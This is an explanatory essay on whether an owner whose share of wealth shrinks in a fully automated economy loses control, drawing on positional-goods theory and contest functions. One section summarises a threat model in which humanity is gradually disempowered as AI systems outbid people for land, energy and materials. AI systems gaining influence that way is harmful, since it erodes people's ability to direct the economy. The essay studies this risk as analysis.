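# Absolute and relative wealth: does an owner whose share falls lose control?

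## What happens to an owner who spends while others reinvest?

Absolute wealth is the amount a person owns. Relative wealth is that amount compared with what other people own. It can be measured as a share, which is an owner's wealth divided by the total wealth of all owners. In a growing economy, absolute and relative wealth can move in opposite directions. If one owner's fortune doubles while every other fortune triples, that owner can buy more than before but holds a smaller share of the total.

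The distinction matters in recent writing about artificial intelligence (AI) because some economists expect advanced AI to make capital, meaning everything productive apart from human work, such as machines, buildings and software, the source of nearly all income. Suppose they are right, and AI systems and robots do the work, wages are a negligible part of income, and people live on the returns from what they own. Suppose also that every AI system is aligned with its owner, meaning that it faithfully follows the instructions of that person or group and manages their wealth as well as any other system could. Owners then differ mainly in how much they started with and how much they spend. A consuming owner spends part of its returns on its own life and projects, while a reinvesting owner puts nearly all of them back into growth.

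### The brake that automation removes

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They use hammers as an example to explain the past. When a rich saver buys more hammers and the number of workers stays the same, each extra hammer adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls for every owner of hammers. An hour of work becomes more valuable because workers have more tools, and wages rise. If returns fall steeply enough, owners as a group end up with less income than they had before they all started saving more.

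In economists' terms, capital and labour are gross complements, or the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that, at least for the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. So capital accumulation has tended to correct itself, whatever else was increasing inequality.

Once robots can do manual work, new machines no longer need workers to be useful. Returns then hold up as capital grows, and the share of income that goes to its owners rises towards 100%. According to Trammell and Patel, inequality would settle at a high level if everyone faced the same taxes, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They suggest an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person gets everything. The highest on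 record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But if some people persistently save more than others, nothing stops inequality from rising further.

In their account, the people who end up owning the most start out richest, are the most patient, invest in the right way, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. The right way is roughly the Kelly rule, a formula for how much risk to take to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. It avoids both investing so timidly that others' wealth grows faster and making bets large enough to cause ruin. Brilliance no longer helps, because anyone with a given budget can buy the same AI advice. Neither does founding a company, once the entrepreneurs are themselves machines that somebody owns. The remaining limit on old fortunes is that their holders sometimes spend them, and in this economy neither the spender nor the heirs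 can expect to recover the lost wealth.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), written for the newsletter Economic Forces, that capital's share of income can rise much more easily than it can reach 100%. The share rises if machines can replace workers fairly easily, but it reaches 100% only if people have no comparative advantage in any task or capital grows without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on capital, after depreciation, to stay above what savers demand for waiting (Albrecht suggests 3–5% a year) however much capital there already is. Scarce land or energy could prevent that. Obsolescence might too, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines worth less.

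Labour might also keep its share of income because people may want some things precisely because a person makes or performs them, as with a concert. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, Trammell showed that even a mild taste for such goods could in principle push labour's share up to 100%, because performers stay scarce while everything else becomes plentiful. He doubts this will happen, because inventors keep producing new things to want and products with a fixed identity tend to lose market share to them. Original Coca-Cola, for example, fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth. He adds that some rich people compete for status by buying things and others by having the biggest holdings, and that wealth drifts towards the second group.

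Much of this dispute doesn't affect the comparison between a spender and a saver. A gap opens between them whenever returns are well above zero and one saves more than the other. Albrecht's limits would slow its growth, and would stop it once returns had fallen so far that the saver also preferred to spend. But fifty years of high returns is enough to open most of the gap, whether or not the gap does any harm, and that is a much weaker assumption than high returns forever.

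### Two owners over fifty years

Suppose two owners, A and B, each have 50 units of wealth and earn a return of 20% a year. A consumes half of its return, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. B consumes nothing, so its wealth grows by 20% a year.

| Years elapsed | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 130 | 310 | 29.5% |
| 25 | 542 | 4,770 | 10.2% |
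| 50 | 5,870 | 455,000 | 1.3% |

After *t* years the ratio of A's wealth to B's is (1.1/1.2)^*t*, which halves about every eight years. By year 50 A is 117 times richer than at the start, and its yearly spending has grown by the same factor, from 5 units to nearly 590. But B's return in the next year, about 91,000 units, is more than fifteen times A's total wealth.

Even if A spent only a tenth of its return, its share would fall from half of the total to about 30% over the same fifty years. Higher returns make A richer but shrink its share sooner. At 5% a year, with A again spending half its return, A would be only 3.4 times richer after fifty years but would keep 23% of the total. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, so the higher-return case is the relevant one for them.

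A cannot regain the lost share just by cutting spending later. If A stopped spending in year 50, both owners' wealth would grow at 20% from then on, and A's share would stay at 1.3%. To regain share, A would need higher returns than B, but larger investors usually earn higher returns because they can invest in private companies that small investors cannot.

In fifty years, B has spent nothing on itself and has only built a larger fortune. A person might not live like that, but a family trust might, or a foundation committed to slow spending, and Trammell and Patel expect such bodies to hold a growing share of total wealth. Whether B has gained anything over A depends on what the larger fortune can buy.

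### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People usually describe A's predicament in terms taken from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is about a slightly different problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose its influence to AI without any machine seizing power. Economies and states now serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill those roles, that reason to serve people weakens, and voting or consumer choice may be too weak to replace it.

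Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but steadily lose economic influence compared with the rest of the economy. Growth may be fast and life comfortable, which helps to hide the loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, although the economy looks rich in the statistics. They suggest several ways this could happen. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or producers might stop making the goods people need as human customers become a trivial part of demand.

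Both terms apply to A, with one difference. In the paper, influence passes from humans to AI systems, while here it passes from one owner to another, and B's machines do exactly what B wants. If influence over the economy follows spending power, A in year 50 fits the description of relative disempowerment. It is less clear whether A could later become absolutely disempowered. An owner 117 times richer than before ought to be able to buy food, but that depends on prices, which B's bidding could raise.

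### If people own the machines, are they safe?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on the concentration of power, does not believe the economic half of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he grants that people will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and aligned AI can invest it for them. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition should push their wages down to the cost of running the hardware, because it is easy to make more AI workers. They would then have nothing left to save. If their wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them. Davidson concludes that economic power may become extremely concentrated among people, but that people as a whole will keep it.

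Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's lead authors, replied in the comments that owning a slice of everything is hard when the economy is changing quickly. He relied on the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which points out that most growth in a technological revolution goes to new firms and new kinds of asset, while an index fund mostly tracks the incumbents. He also objected that property is only as secure as the government that enforces it, and so is any income people draw from taxes on AI. He added that officials can collect money in someone's name without giving that person any say over it, citing Britain's tax authority, which still works in the name of a king who has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is used.

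Davidson answered that people would not have to rely on index funds, because their AI systems could pick investments as venture capitalists do. He also asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on it completely. Another participant replied that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, while a worker who loses her savings can keep earning. An owner in an automated economy, like the pensioner, has no wages to fall back on.

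If AI is fully faithful, Davidson's argument about investment is the stronger one. A commenter on the essay Kulveit cites compares this case to aristocrats entering the industrial revolution with a given percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Much less information would leak away from owners. But the point about the state still holds, because however loyal A's systems are to A, they cannot oblige B or a government to respect A's title. In a later essay, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a corporation and backed by the state's capacity for force. Any model that takes ownership as given therefore assumes something about who holds power.

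Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether capital will stay in human hands, but how it is divided among humans matters more for A. In the example, capital does stay in human hands, and A's share still falls to 1.3%. Davidson partly concedes this problem when he makes the best case against his own view. He writes that people with truthful, aligned AI could keep their fraction of the world's wealth, but that this fraction might be under 1%, and they could lose a vote on what to do with the stars. So his defence of human ownership does not show that a small owner is safe from a large one.

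### Three things control can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which covers at least three different things.

Control can mean being able to live where and how one chooses and to carry out one's own projects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, separates this from getting the world one wants. Someone can see their situation accurately and act on their own values even if the world remains at odds with those values. A, who has nearly 590 units a year to spend, may be such a person.

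Control can also mean a veto over what others do to you. An owner has this veto if others need its consent to take its property, push it off its land or injure it, or if the consequences at least deter them from doing so. The two terms in *Gradual Disempowerment* leave this out, since a person who lives comfortably by someone else's permission still has their basic needs met and may still have some influence. The veto is easy to overlook. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. A reader attributed the sentiment to a "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors". Mowshowitz accepts that the good reason to fear inequality is that enough wealth turns into power.

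An owner's income alone does not determine whether they have a veto. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing the proceeds of automation and distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it. A person on a universal basic income depends on the state to keep paying it, while a shareholder can also vote on what the company does. They note that control has more than one dimension, since a large public fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over firms than scattered private shares would.

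Lastly, control can mean a say in where the world goes, including what people build, which laws they live under, and what they do with resources nobody has claimed yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this sense of control when it defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while surviving and prospering. The definition is about the whole species, but a single owner can also lose its say while it continues to prosper.

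Control could mean command of one's own life, a veto over what others do, or a say in where the world goes. Whether A has lost any of these after fifty years depends on how wealth buys it. If it depends on the amount of wealth, A has 117 times the means it began with. If it takes only a certain sum and more adds little, A may have passed that point decades ago, and B's fortune is irrelevant unless B can raise the sum required. If it depends on share, A has fallen from an equal share to 1.3%. The question is then which of the three kinds of control depend on share.

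## What makes a good positional?

An economy that doubles its output can double the number of phones but not the number of houses on the seafront. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" for things like those houses. He thought people would keep expecting growth to bring them such goods and would keep being disappointed. If a large share of wealth buys anything that a large amount does not, positional goods are the obvious candidates. But economists and philosophers have since used the term for several different things, and a falling share does not threaten all of them in the same way.

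### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. The material economy covers output that keeps rising as labour becomes more productive, which means physical goods and any services that machines can take over without customers noticing a decline. The positional economy covers whatever is scarce in an absolute or social sense, or gets worse as more people use it. Nature and history limit the supply of landscapes and Old Masters. The limit on leadership jobs is social, since a firm could split one job among ten people but none of them would then be the leader. Visitors spoil an undiscovered tourist destination just by arriving, even if it stays as beautiful as before.

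Hirsch never gave a short definition. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from his examples: a positional good is a scarce good whose supply, at least in the short or medium term, is fixed or can be increased only slightly without a loss of quality. Seawater doesn't qualify because it is plentiful, though finite. Suburbs do, because builders can add only a few houses without ruining the neighbourhood. The good must also have no close substitute that people can produce freely. Tyssedal suggests "fixed-supply good" as a clearer name, because such a good is positional only in the sense that a person's position in some other ranking, usually of income or wealth, determines whether they get it.

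Hirsch saw three possible results when too many people want a good in fixed supply. If nothing restricts access, people crowd in and the good deteriorates. A suburb, for example, loses its access to the countryside when developers build another suburb beyond it. If property rights or zoning rules restrict access, the good is in effect auctioned, and only those who can pay the final price get it. His main example of this was land for leisure. The third result applies to leadership jobs. Employers screen harder, so applicants spend longer in education to reach posts that once required less of it, while the number of posts stays the same.

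Being outbid at auction is the most obvious danger for A, the consuming owner whose share of wealth fell to 1.3% over fifty years. Suppose two seafront plots come up for sale in year 50. If B wants both, A will get neither, because B can easily outbid it. A's growth in wealth does not help it here, although it has made phones much easier to afford.

### Power needs someone to have power over

The economist Ugo Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, thinks Hirsch used "positional" for two different kinds of good. An unspoilt beach is an ordinary scarce good. People can enjoy it independently of one another, and usually enjoy it more when others stay away. Power is different, because nobody can dominate unless somebody else submits. Pagano describes this as one person consuming a positive amount of power while another consumes a negative amount. He reserves "positional" for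 goods of this sort, as distinct from goods in fixed supply.

He illustrates the idea with Robinson Crusoe. Alone on his island, Robinson can't tell public goods from private ones, and he can't consume power at all. Once Friday arrives, the possibilities are these:

| Type of good | Robinson | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | + | + |
| Private good owned by Robinson | + | 0 |
| Private good owned by Friday | 0 | + |
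| Positional good, Robinson on top | + | − |
| Positional good, Friday on top | − | + |
| Public bad | − | − |

The economist Massimiliano Vatiero expresses the signs as equations in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the amounts that two people consume. For a private good, *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *X*, where *X* is the total produced. For a public good, *x*₁ = *x*₂ = *X*, because both consume all of it. For a pure positional good, *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0. Growth can raise *X*, so both people can have more of a private or public good, but their amounts of a pure positional good must still sum to zero.

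People can still spend a great deal on a good whose total is zero. Vatiero's example is San Gimignano, a medieval town in Tuscany where aristocratic families built about eighty towers to display their power and wealth. They left a brick-wide gap between neighboring towers. According to Vatiero, they did this to keep out families who could not afford a whole tower, since sharing a wall would have been cheaper.

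Pagano shows why such spending tends to be excessive. Another unit of a private good is worth producing if the buyer values it at more than it costs. For a public good, we add up the unit's value to everybody. For a strictly positional good, we subtract the harm to the people whose position it lowers. Suppose another metre of tower is worth 10 to the family that builds it and does 8 worth of harm to its neighbours. The town as a whole gains only if the metre costs less than 2, but the family will build at any cost below 10.

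The same reasoning suggests why B might keep reinvesting everything even after it has enough. Pagano observes that people's capacity to enjoy wealth may be limited, but their drive to accumulate it for status and power need not be, because rivals can cancel any lead by accumulating more.

Some goods are public within a group but positional between groups. National security is the textbook public good, because an extra unit of it protects every resident of a country equally. But it can make the residents of a rival country less secure by the same amount. It is then a positional good between the two countries, which is how arms races start. If B pays for an army, A may gain or lose from it, depending on whether A lives in the same country as B or in a rival one.

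### Comparisons and competitive means

Most economists who write about positional goods follow Robert Frank, who uses the term in a different sense again. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he applies it to goods whose value depends most heavily on comparison with what others have. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. Offered four weeks of holiday where others get six, or two weeks where others get one, most say they would take the four weeks. Houses are therefore positional in Frank's sense, even though builders can always put up more of them, and holidays are not. Envy is only part of the explanation, because a family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send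 its children to a worse school.

Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who define positional goods as goods whose absolute value to their possessors depends on the possessors' place in the distribution of the good (Brighouse 2004, *More on Positional Goods*). Their main examples are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. Tyssedal points out that these are largely things people compete with, whereas Hirsch was interested in the things they compete for. A degree, for example, is a means of getting an attractive job. Wealth fits the philosophers' definition whenever its owner has to bid against somebody else. A's money has become less useful for buying seafront, though far more useful for buying phones.

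"Place in the distribution" could mean rank or the size of the gap. Yvette Drissen's *A Losing Game* takes up this distinction from Harel Ben Shahar's *Positional Goods and the Size of Inequality* (2018). With an ordinal positional good, only rank matters, so being overtaken does the same harm whether the rival is slightly or far ahead. With a cardinal positional good, a wider gap does more harm. Housing is an example of a cardinal good, since what a buyer's money can get depends on how much others are willing to spend.

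The distinction affects what A's 1.3% share means. After one year, A has 55 units and B has 60. If only rank counts, A has already lost while holding about 48% of all wealth, and the next forty-nine years make no difference. A shrinking share does increasing harm only where the size of the gap matters. Economists describe how much the gap matters with contest functions, formulas that convert each side's spending into its chance of winning or its share of the prize.

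### Keeping what one already holds

Suppose A and B each owned half of a coastline in year 0. B has since become far richer, but A still owns the same half. A can keep it as long as the law protects the title, A can afford the upkeep and A does not choose to sell, so the two can go on owning half each. Pagano accepts that people can share naturally scarce goods equally, and thinks they probably will where they have similar wealth, standing and tastes.

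People's amounts of power over others add up to zero, so dividing that power equally gives each person none. A holder can also lose power without anyone selling or seizing anything, because A's power over B weakens when B becomes stronger.

An equal division at zero, where nobody commands anybody, may be exactly what A needs. A has no power over B, but B has none over A, which is enough to give A a veto over what others do to it. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, reaches a related conclusion about the argument that even people who care mainly about the worst off should want positional goods shared equally. Cass finds that the argument runs into problems with education and wealth, but that a version of it works for a person's status as a citizen. An owner who wants only to avoid being dominated may therefore need a much smaller share than one who wants to direct what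 others do.

### Is positional competition zero-sum?

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, in which "what winners win, losers lose", and many later writers repeat the claim. Drissen thinks it holds for quantities of a fixed good, since if one person gets a plot of land, another does not. But it usually fails for value, which is what the philosophers' definition concerns. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to lead their party, but Ana has wanted this all her life and Ben only rather likes the idea. If Ana wins, she gains more than Ben loses. In other cases the loser loses more than the winner gains. A gain of 5 might come with a loss of 1 or of 10. Drissen proposes calling these contests "win-lose", which means only that one side's gain involves some loss for the other.

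Tyssedal adds that if supply is only nearly fixed, a newcomer can sometimes get a house without anyone else losing one. He also notes that Hirsch himself usually complained that these contests are worse than zero-sum, because the competitors waste so much effort. For example, San Gimignano's families paid for about eighty towers, though only one could be the tallest.

Calling a fixed-supply good "win-lose" exaggerates the danger to someone who already owns it. If B offers a price for A's coastline that A is glad to accept, both gain, and the loser is whoever else hoped to buy it. A rich rival raises the value of what A owns, but also the price of what A has yet to buy. Strictly positional goods, such as dominance over others, offer the losing side no such compensation.

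### Can people simply climb a different ladder?

Another reply to Hirsch is that a society can have many contests at once. Will Wilkinson, a libertarian policy writer, argued in 2006 that each contest has only one winner but nothing limits the number of contests. Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, objected that people also rank the contests. A world-class Scrabble player gets little respect from anyone who doesn't play Scrabble, while a world-class footballer gets invited to parties, and both of them know it. Wilkinson answered that no such ranking is widely shared, and asked whether a star quarterback stands above or below the Chief Justice. The best player in a football-mad Texas town feels important, and a famous professional he never meets doesn't change how he feels.

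Vlad Tarko's *Polycentric status contests* (2026) gives the optimistic side a model of how suppliers respond when the prices of positional goods change. It predicts that markets tend to break the worst status hierarchies into competing ones and turn the most damaging contests into more beneficial contests for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often prop up a single dominant hierarchy.

Wilkinson is probably right about status. Frank, who disagrees with his conclusions, also finds that people compare themselves mainly with those around them. A could live contentedly among its peers and hardly think about B. But the argument does not extend much beyond status. In a comment on Farrell's post, Chris Bertram pointed out that people want houses in beautiful places because they are good places to live, and that losing one to a richer bidder leaves them worse off whatever it does to their status.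 Power is even harder to opt out of, because a resident can't escape the reach of whoever commands the police as easily as a bored Scrabble player can leave the club.

### A test for what an owner can lose

Three questions help establish whether a falling share threatens something A values: is its supply fixed, does one party's gain require another's loss, and can others make an existing holder lose it? The last includes losses in which nothing changes hands, as when a neighbour builds a taller tower and the holder no longer owns the tallest.

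| Good | Is supply fixed? | Does a gain require a loss? | Can others force a holder to give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | No | No | By theft, but the owner can buy another |
| A plot of seafront | Yes | Among rival buyers, though a willing seller gains | Only through force, law or the cost of keeping it |
| The tallest tower | Yes, there is only one | Yes | Yes, by building higher |
| Power over another person | Yes, the total is always zero | Yes | Yes, by becoming stronger |

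A began with half of everything, so it matters a great deal whether others can dislodge a holder, which the last column shows. Where they cannot, A keeps what it already holds when its share of wealth falls, and can lose out only on what it has not yet bought.

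## When does a contest reward share, and when amount?

When others can force an owner to give something up, how much the owner keeps depends on what each side puts into the struggle, which economists call a contest. Lawsuits, elections, patent races and wars are all contests, because effort by one side lowers the other side's chances. The outcome also depends on the contest function, the formula that turns spending into results. With the same two fortunes, the poorer side can end up with almost nothing under one function and almost half of what is at stake under another.

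### Contests that depend on the ratio

Economists most often use the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock applied in 1980 to rent-seeking, meaning competition for favours such as a monopoly licence. If A spends *x* and B spends *y*, A's chance of winning is

*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures the contest's decisiveness. At *m* = 1, A's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a raffle where each unit of spending buys one ticket. The contest approaches a coin toss as *m* falls towards zero. As *m* grows without limit, the bigger spender's chance of winning approaches certainty, which is how Frederick Lanchester's equations treat battles.

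Suppose A and B put all their wealth into one contest in year 50, when B is 77.5 times as rich. A's chance of winning is about 10% at *m* = 0.5, 1.3% at *m* = 1 and 0.02% at *m* = 2. Making both owners a thousand times richer would not change these chances, because the extra factor cancels. So the 117-fold growth in A's wealth since year 0 does not improve its chance here.

*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys several ways to derive this formula. In one, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by random luck, and the better performance wins. Higher decisiveness means that luck varies less. In another, firms pay for experiments, and the firm that finds the best idea gets the patent. If A pays for 13 of 1,000 equally promising experiments, it has a 1.3% chance of having paid for the best one, so *m* = 1 follows from the set-up.

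An advantage unrelated to money can offset a small share. In the model of lawsuits and lobbying in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025), A's odds of winning are the ratio of A's spending to B's, multiplied by how much easier A's case is to prove and by how far the judge already leans A's way. If each advantage is nine to one, together they multiply A's odds by 81, which slightly more than offsets B's higher spending, and A wins 51% of the time. But B's lead in wealth doubles about every eight years, so eight years later A would win only about 34% of the time. The judge may also lean towards the richer side to begin with.

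### Contests that depend on the gap

In the difference form, also called the logistic form, A's chance depends on how many more units B spends:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*))),

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k* plays the role of decisiveness. Equal enrichment can mean multiplying both sides' spending by the same number or adding the same sum to both, and the two forms react differently.

| A's and B's spending | A's chance, ratio form (*m* = 1) | A's chance, difference form (*k* = 0.04) |
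|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 25% | 31% |
| 100 and 300 (both multiplied by ten) | 25% | 0.03% |
| 1,010 and 1,030 (1,000 added to both) | 49.5% | 31% |

Returns on capital multiply wealth, so the second row applies to owners in a growing economy. Even if A kept its share, growth would widen the gap in units and lower A's chance of winning under the difference form. In the standard example, A's share also falls. With *k* = 0.04, A's chance is 45% after one year, 15% after five, and below 0.1% after ten, when A still holds 29.5% of all wealth.

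Luck also explains this contrast. A contest takes the difference form when luck is added to effort instead of multiplying it. A fixed amount of luck can often make up a gap of 20 units, but hardly ever a gap of 200.

In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions lead to each form. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists the five that both share:

- The chances lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
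- More effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others'.
- Only efforts count, so swapping two contestants' efforts swaps their chances.
- In a contest among only some of the contestants, their chances keep the same proportions as in the full contest.
- The efforts of outsiders do not affect that smaller contest.

These leave only functions of the type *f*(*x*) / (*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)), where *f* measures the impact of effort. Scale invariance is the further assumption that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number changes nobody's chances. Doubling *x* must then multiply *f*(*x*) by the same factor whatever *x* was, and likewise for tripling and so on. Only powers such as *x*^*m* do this, so the result is the ratio form. The alternative is translation invariance, the assumption that adding the same amount to everyone's effort changes nobody's chances. Adding a unit to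 *x* must then always multiply *f*(*x*) by the same factor. Only exponentials such as *e*^(*kx*) do this, and they give the difference form. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) points out that the proofs need at least three contestants, so a world containing only A and B could follow some other rule.

Other assumptions blur the split. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, replace the condition about smaller contests and obtain a family of functions that includes

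1/2 + (*β*/2) × ln(*x*/*y*),

cut off at 0 and 1. It compares the difference between the logarithms of the two efforts, so it is a difference form, yet it is also scale invariant. It is harsher on A than the ordinary ratio form can be. With B spending 77.5 times as much, A's chance is exactly zero whenever *β* is above 0.23.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the difference form, later worried that it gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same advantage as 3 against 2. Any sensible allowance for chance would make the larger battle closer to even.

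### Peace, surrender and the price of winning

Hirshleifer proposed the difference form partly because the ratio form rules out peace. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) observes that under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends anything at all. If both sides disarmed, either could go from half the prize to all of it by spending a trivial sum. So disarmament can't last when each side simply makes its best reply to the other.

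Under the difference form, an unarmed side still keeps something. If B spends 50 units, *k* = 0.04 and A spends nothing, A keeps about 12%. Hirshleifer explains that even an unopposed victor has to find and extract the spoils, which takes resources. Peace can therefore last. If the prize is worth 100 and nobody is armed, the first unit spent on fighting raises the spender's chance of winning by one percentage point. That is worth one unit, which only offsets the unit spent, so neither side gains by starting a fight and each takes 50.

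In another of Hirshleifer's examples, only one side surrenders. It values the prize at 100, while its opponent values it at 400. The opponent spends about 66 and gets 93% of the prize. The side that surrenders spends nothing and keeps 7%, because matching its opponent would mean spending more than it could gain. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form suited places with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. When there are many small contestants, they may not take part at all. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that at most one contestant spends anything unless luck plays only a small role.

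In these examples, spending depends on what the prize is worth, so the earlier calculation, in which both owners bet everything they had, is a worst case for A. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, calculate that under the ratio form, two sides competing for a prize of fixed value each spend *m*/4 of that value, for *m* up to 1. If the prize is worth 1,000 and *m* = 1, each spends 250. In year 25 A has 542 units and can afford this, so it wins half the time even though B is almost nine times as rich. B could spend more, but the extra chance of winning would not be worth the money.

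That result requires both owners to value the prize equally. If they don't, then at *m* = 1 each side's chance of winning equals its valuation divided by the sum of the two valuations. A copper mine is worth roughly the same sum to either owner, so A needs only enough wealth to compete for it. But the right to decide how a city develops has no market value, and B may be willing to pay 77.5 times as much as A for it because B is 77.5 times as rich. A's chance then drops back to 1.3%. So A's falling share hurts it most in contests over things that owners want for their own sake, which include much of what gives an owner a say in the world's future.

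### Head starts and draws

Many contests give people a head start before they spend anything. A citizen has a vote, for example, and a defendant has the presumption of innocence. Yu models this by giving each contestant an impact of *b* + *ax*^*r*, where *b* is the head start, *x* is effort, *a* is the effectiveness of effort and *r* is the decisiveness of the contest. A contestant's chance of winning is their own impact divided by the total impact of all contestants.

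Yu shows that head starts are incompatible with scale invariance using an example with three contestants, who spend 2, 1 and 0 and each have a head start of 1. Their impacts are 3, 2 and 1, so the one who spends nothing wins one time in six. If the other two double their spending, the impacts become 5, 3 and 1, and the contestant who spends nothing wins only one time in nine, because the same head start is now a smaller share of the total impact. Yu therefore applies scale invariance only to the impact that effort adds. If one assumes that a contestant who makes no effort might as well be absent, head starts disappear from the theory.

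A fixed head start therefore helps A less as spending grows. If both owners had a head start of 1,000 units, it would far exceed their 50 units of wealth in year 0, but by year 50 A's chance of winning would be only 1.5%. If only A had a head start, it would have to be nearly 146,000 units, about 25 times A's wealth, for A to win one contest in four.

Economists allow for draws by adding a constant *s* to the denominator, so that A's chance of winning becomes *x* / (*s* + *x* + *y*). Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of *s* as the effort of a third contestant, Nature, whose victory is a draw. An owner who wants only a veto over what others do to it may be content with a draw, which leaves things as they were. If *s* = 1,000 and both sides spend all their wealth, the chance of a draw is 91% in year 0, 69% in year 10, 16% in year 25 and 0.2% in year 50. The chance falls because total spending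 grows, not because A's share shrinks. If A had kept pace with B, total spending would be higher and a draw even less likely. Fixed obstacles therefore protect a veto only while both sides have little to spend.

### When more spending stops helping

In all the functions so far, extra spending keeps adding to a side's impact. In some contests it probably doesn't, because a voter can watch only so many advertisements and a judge can read only so many briefs. The general formula *f*(*x*) / (*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)) allows for this if *f* flattens out.

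Suppose spending *x* units has an impact of *x* / (*x* + 1,000). Spending 1,000 units buys half of the maximum impact, 9,000 buys 90%, and no amount buys all of it. In year 50, A's wealth gives it an impact of 0.854 and B's gives it 0.998, so A's chance of winning is about 46%.

| Years elapsed | A's share of wealth | A's chance with saturation at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 33% |
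| 25 | 10.2% | 30% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 46% |

Where returns saturate, absolute wealth eventually protects A, but A's chance of winning first falls to just under 28% around year 19, when A has about 300 units and B about 1,600. From then on, B is close enough to saturation that its impact grows by a smaller percentage each year than A's does. A's chance therefore recovers, even though its share of wealth keeps falling.

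A's chance of winning depends heavily on the scale at which spending saturates. If the 1,000 in the formula were a million, A's chance in year 50 would be 1.8%, hardly better than its share. Any rise in that scale helps B at A's expense, for example if someone invents a more expensive kind of persuasion or weapon that works where cheaper kinds have stopped working. An owner who relies on saturation is therefore vulnerable if a rival can raise the saturation point.

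### The paradox of power

So far each side has brought money to the contest from outside. But in a lawless economy, fighting takes resources away from production. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones there because they have reason to fight harder.

In the simplest version, A and B together have one unit of resources. A puts *a* into fighting and B puts *b*. They use the rest to produce goods, one for one, so a total output of 1 − *a* − *b* goes into a common pool. A gets the fraction *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the pool, and B gets the remainder. Each side puts more into fighting until the gain from a larger fraction equals the loss from a smaller pool. For A this happens when *b*(1 − *a* − *b*) = *a*(*a* + *b*), and for B the same condition holds with *a* and *b* exchanged.

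If each side starts with at least a quarter of the total resources, the solution is *a* = *b* = 1/4. Fighting uses up half of all resources, and each side ends up with a quarter of the original total, even if one began with 70% and the other with 30%.

A side that starts with less than a quarter of all resources can't put that much into fighting. It puts in everything it has, so *a* equals its share of all resources. B's condition then simplifies to (*a* + *b*)² = *a*. Total fighting is therefore √*a*, and A's fraction of the output, *a* / √*a*, is also √*a*. In the standard example, A has 1.27% of all resources in year 50, and the square root of that is 11.3%. Fighting uses up 11.3% of resources and A takes 11.3% of what is left, so it ends with 10% of the original total, nearly eight times what it started with. B puts about a tenth of its resources into fighting and ends with 79% of the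 original total instead of 98.7%.

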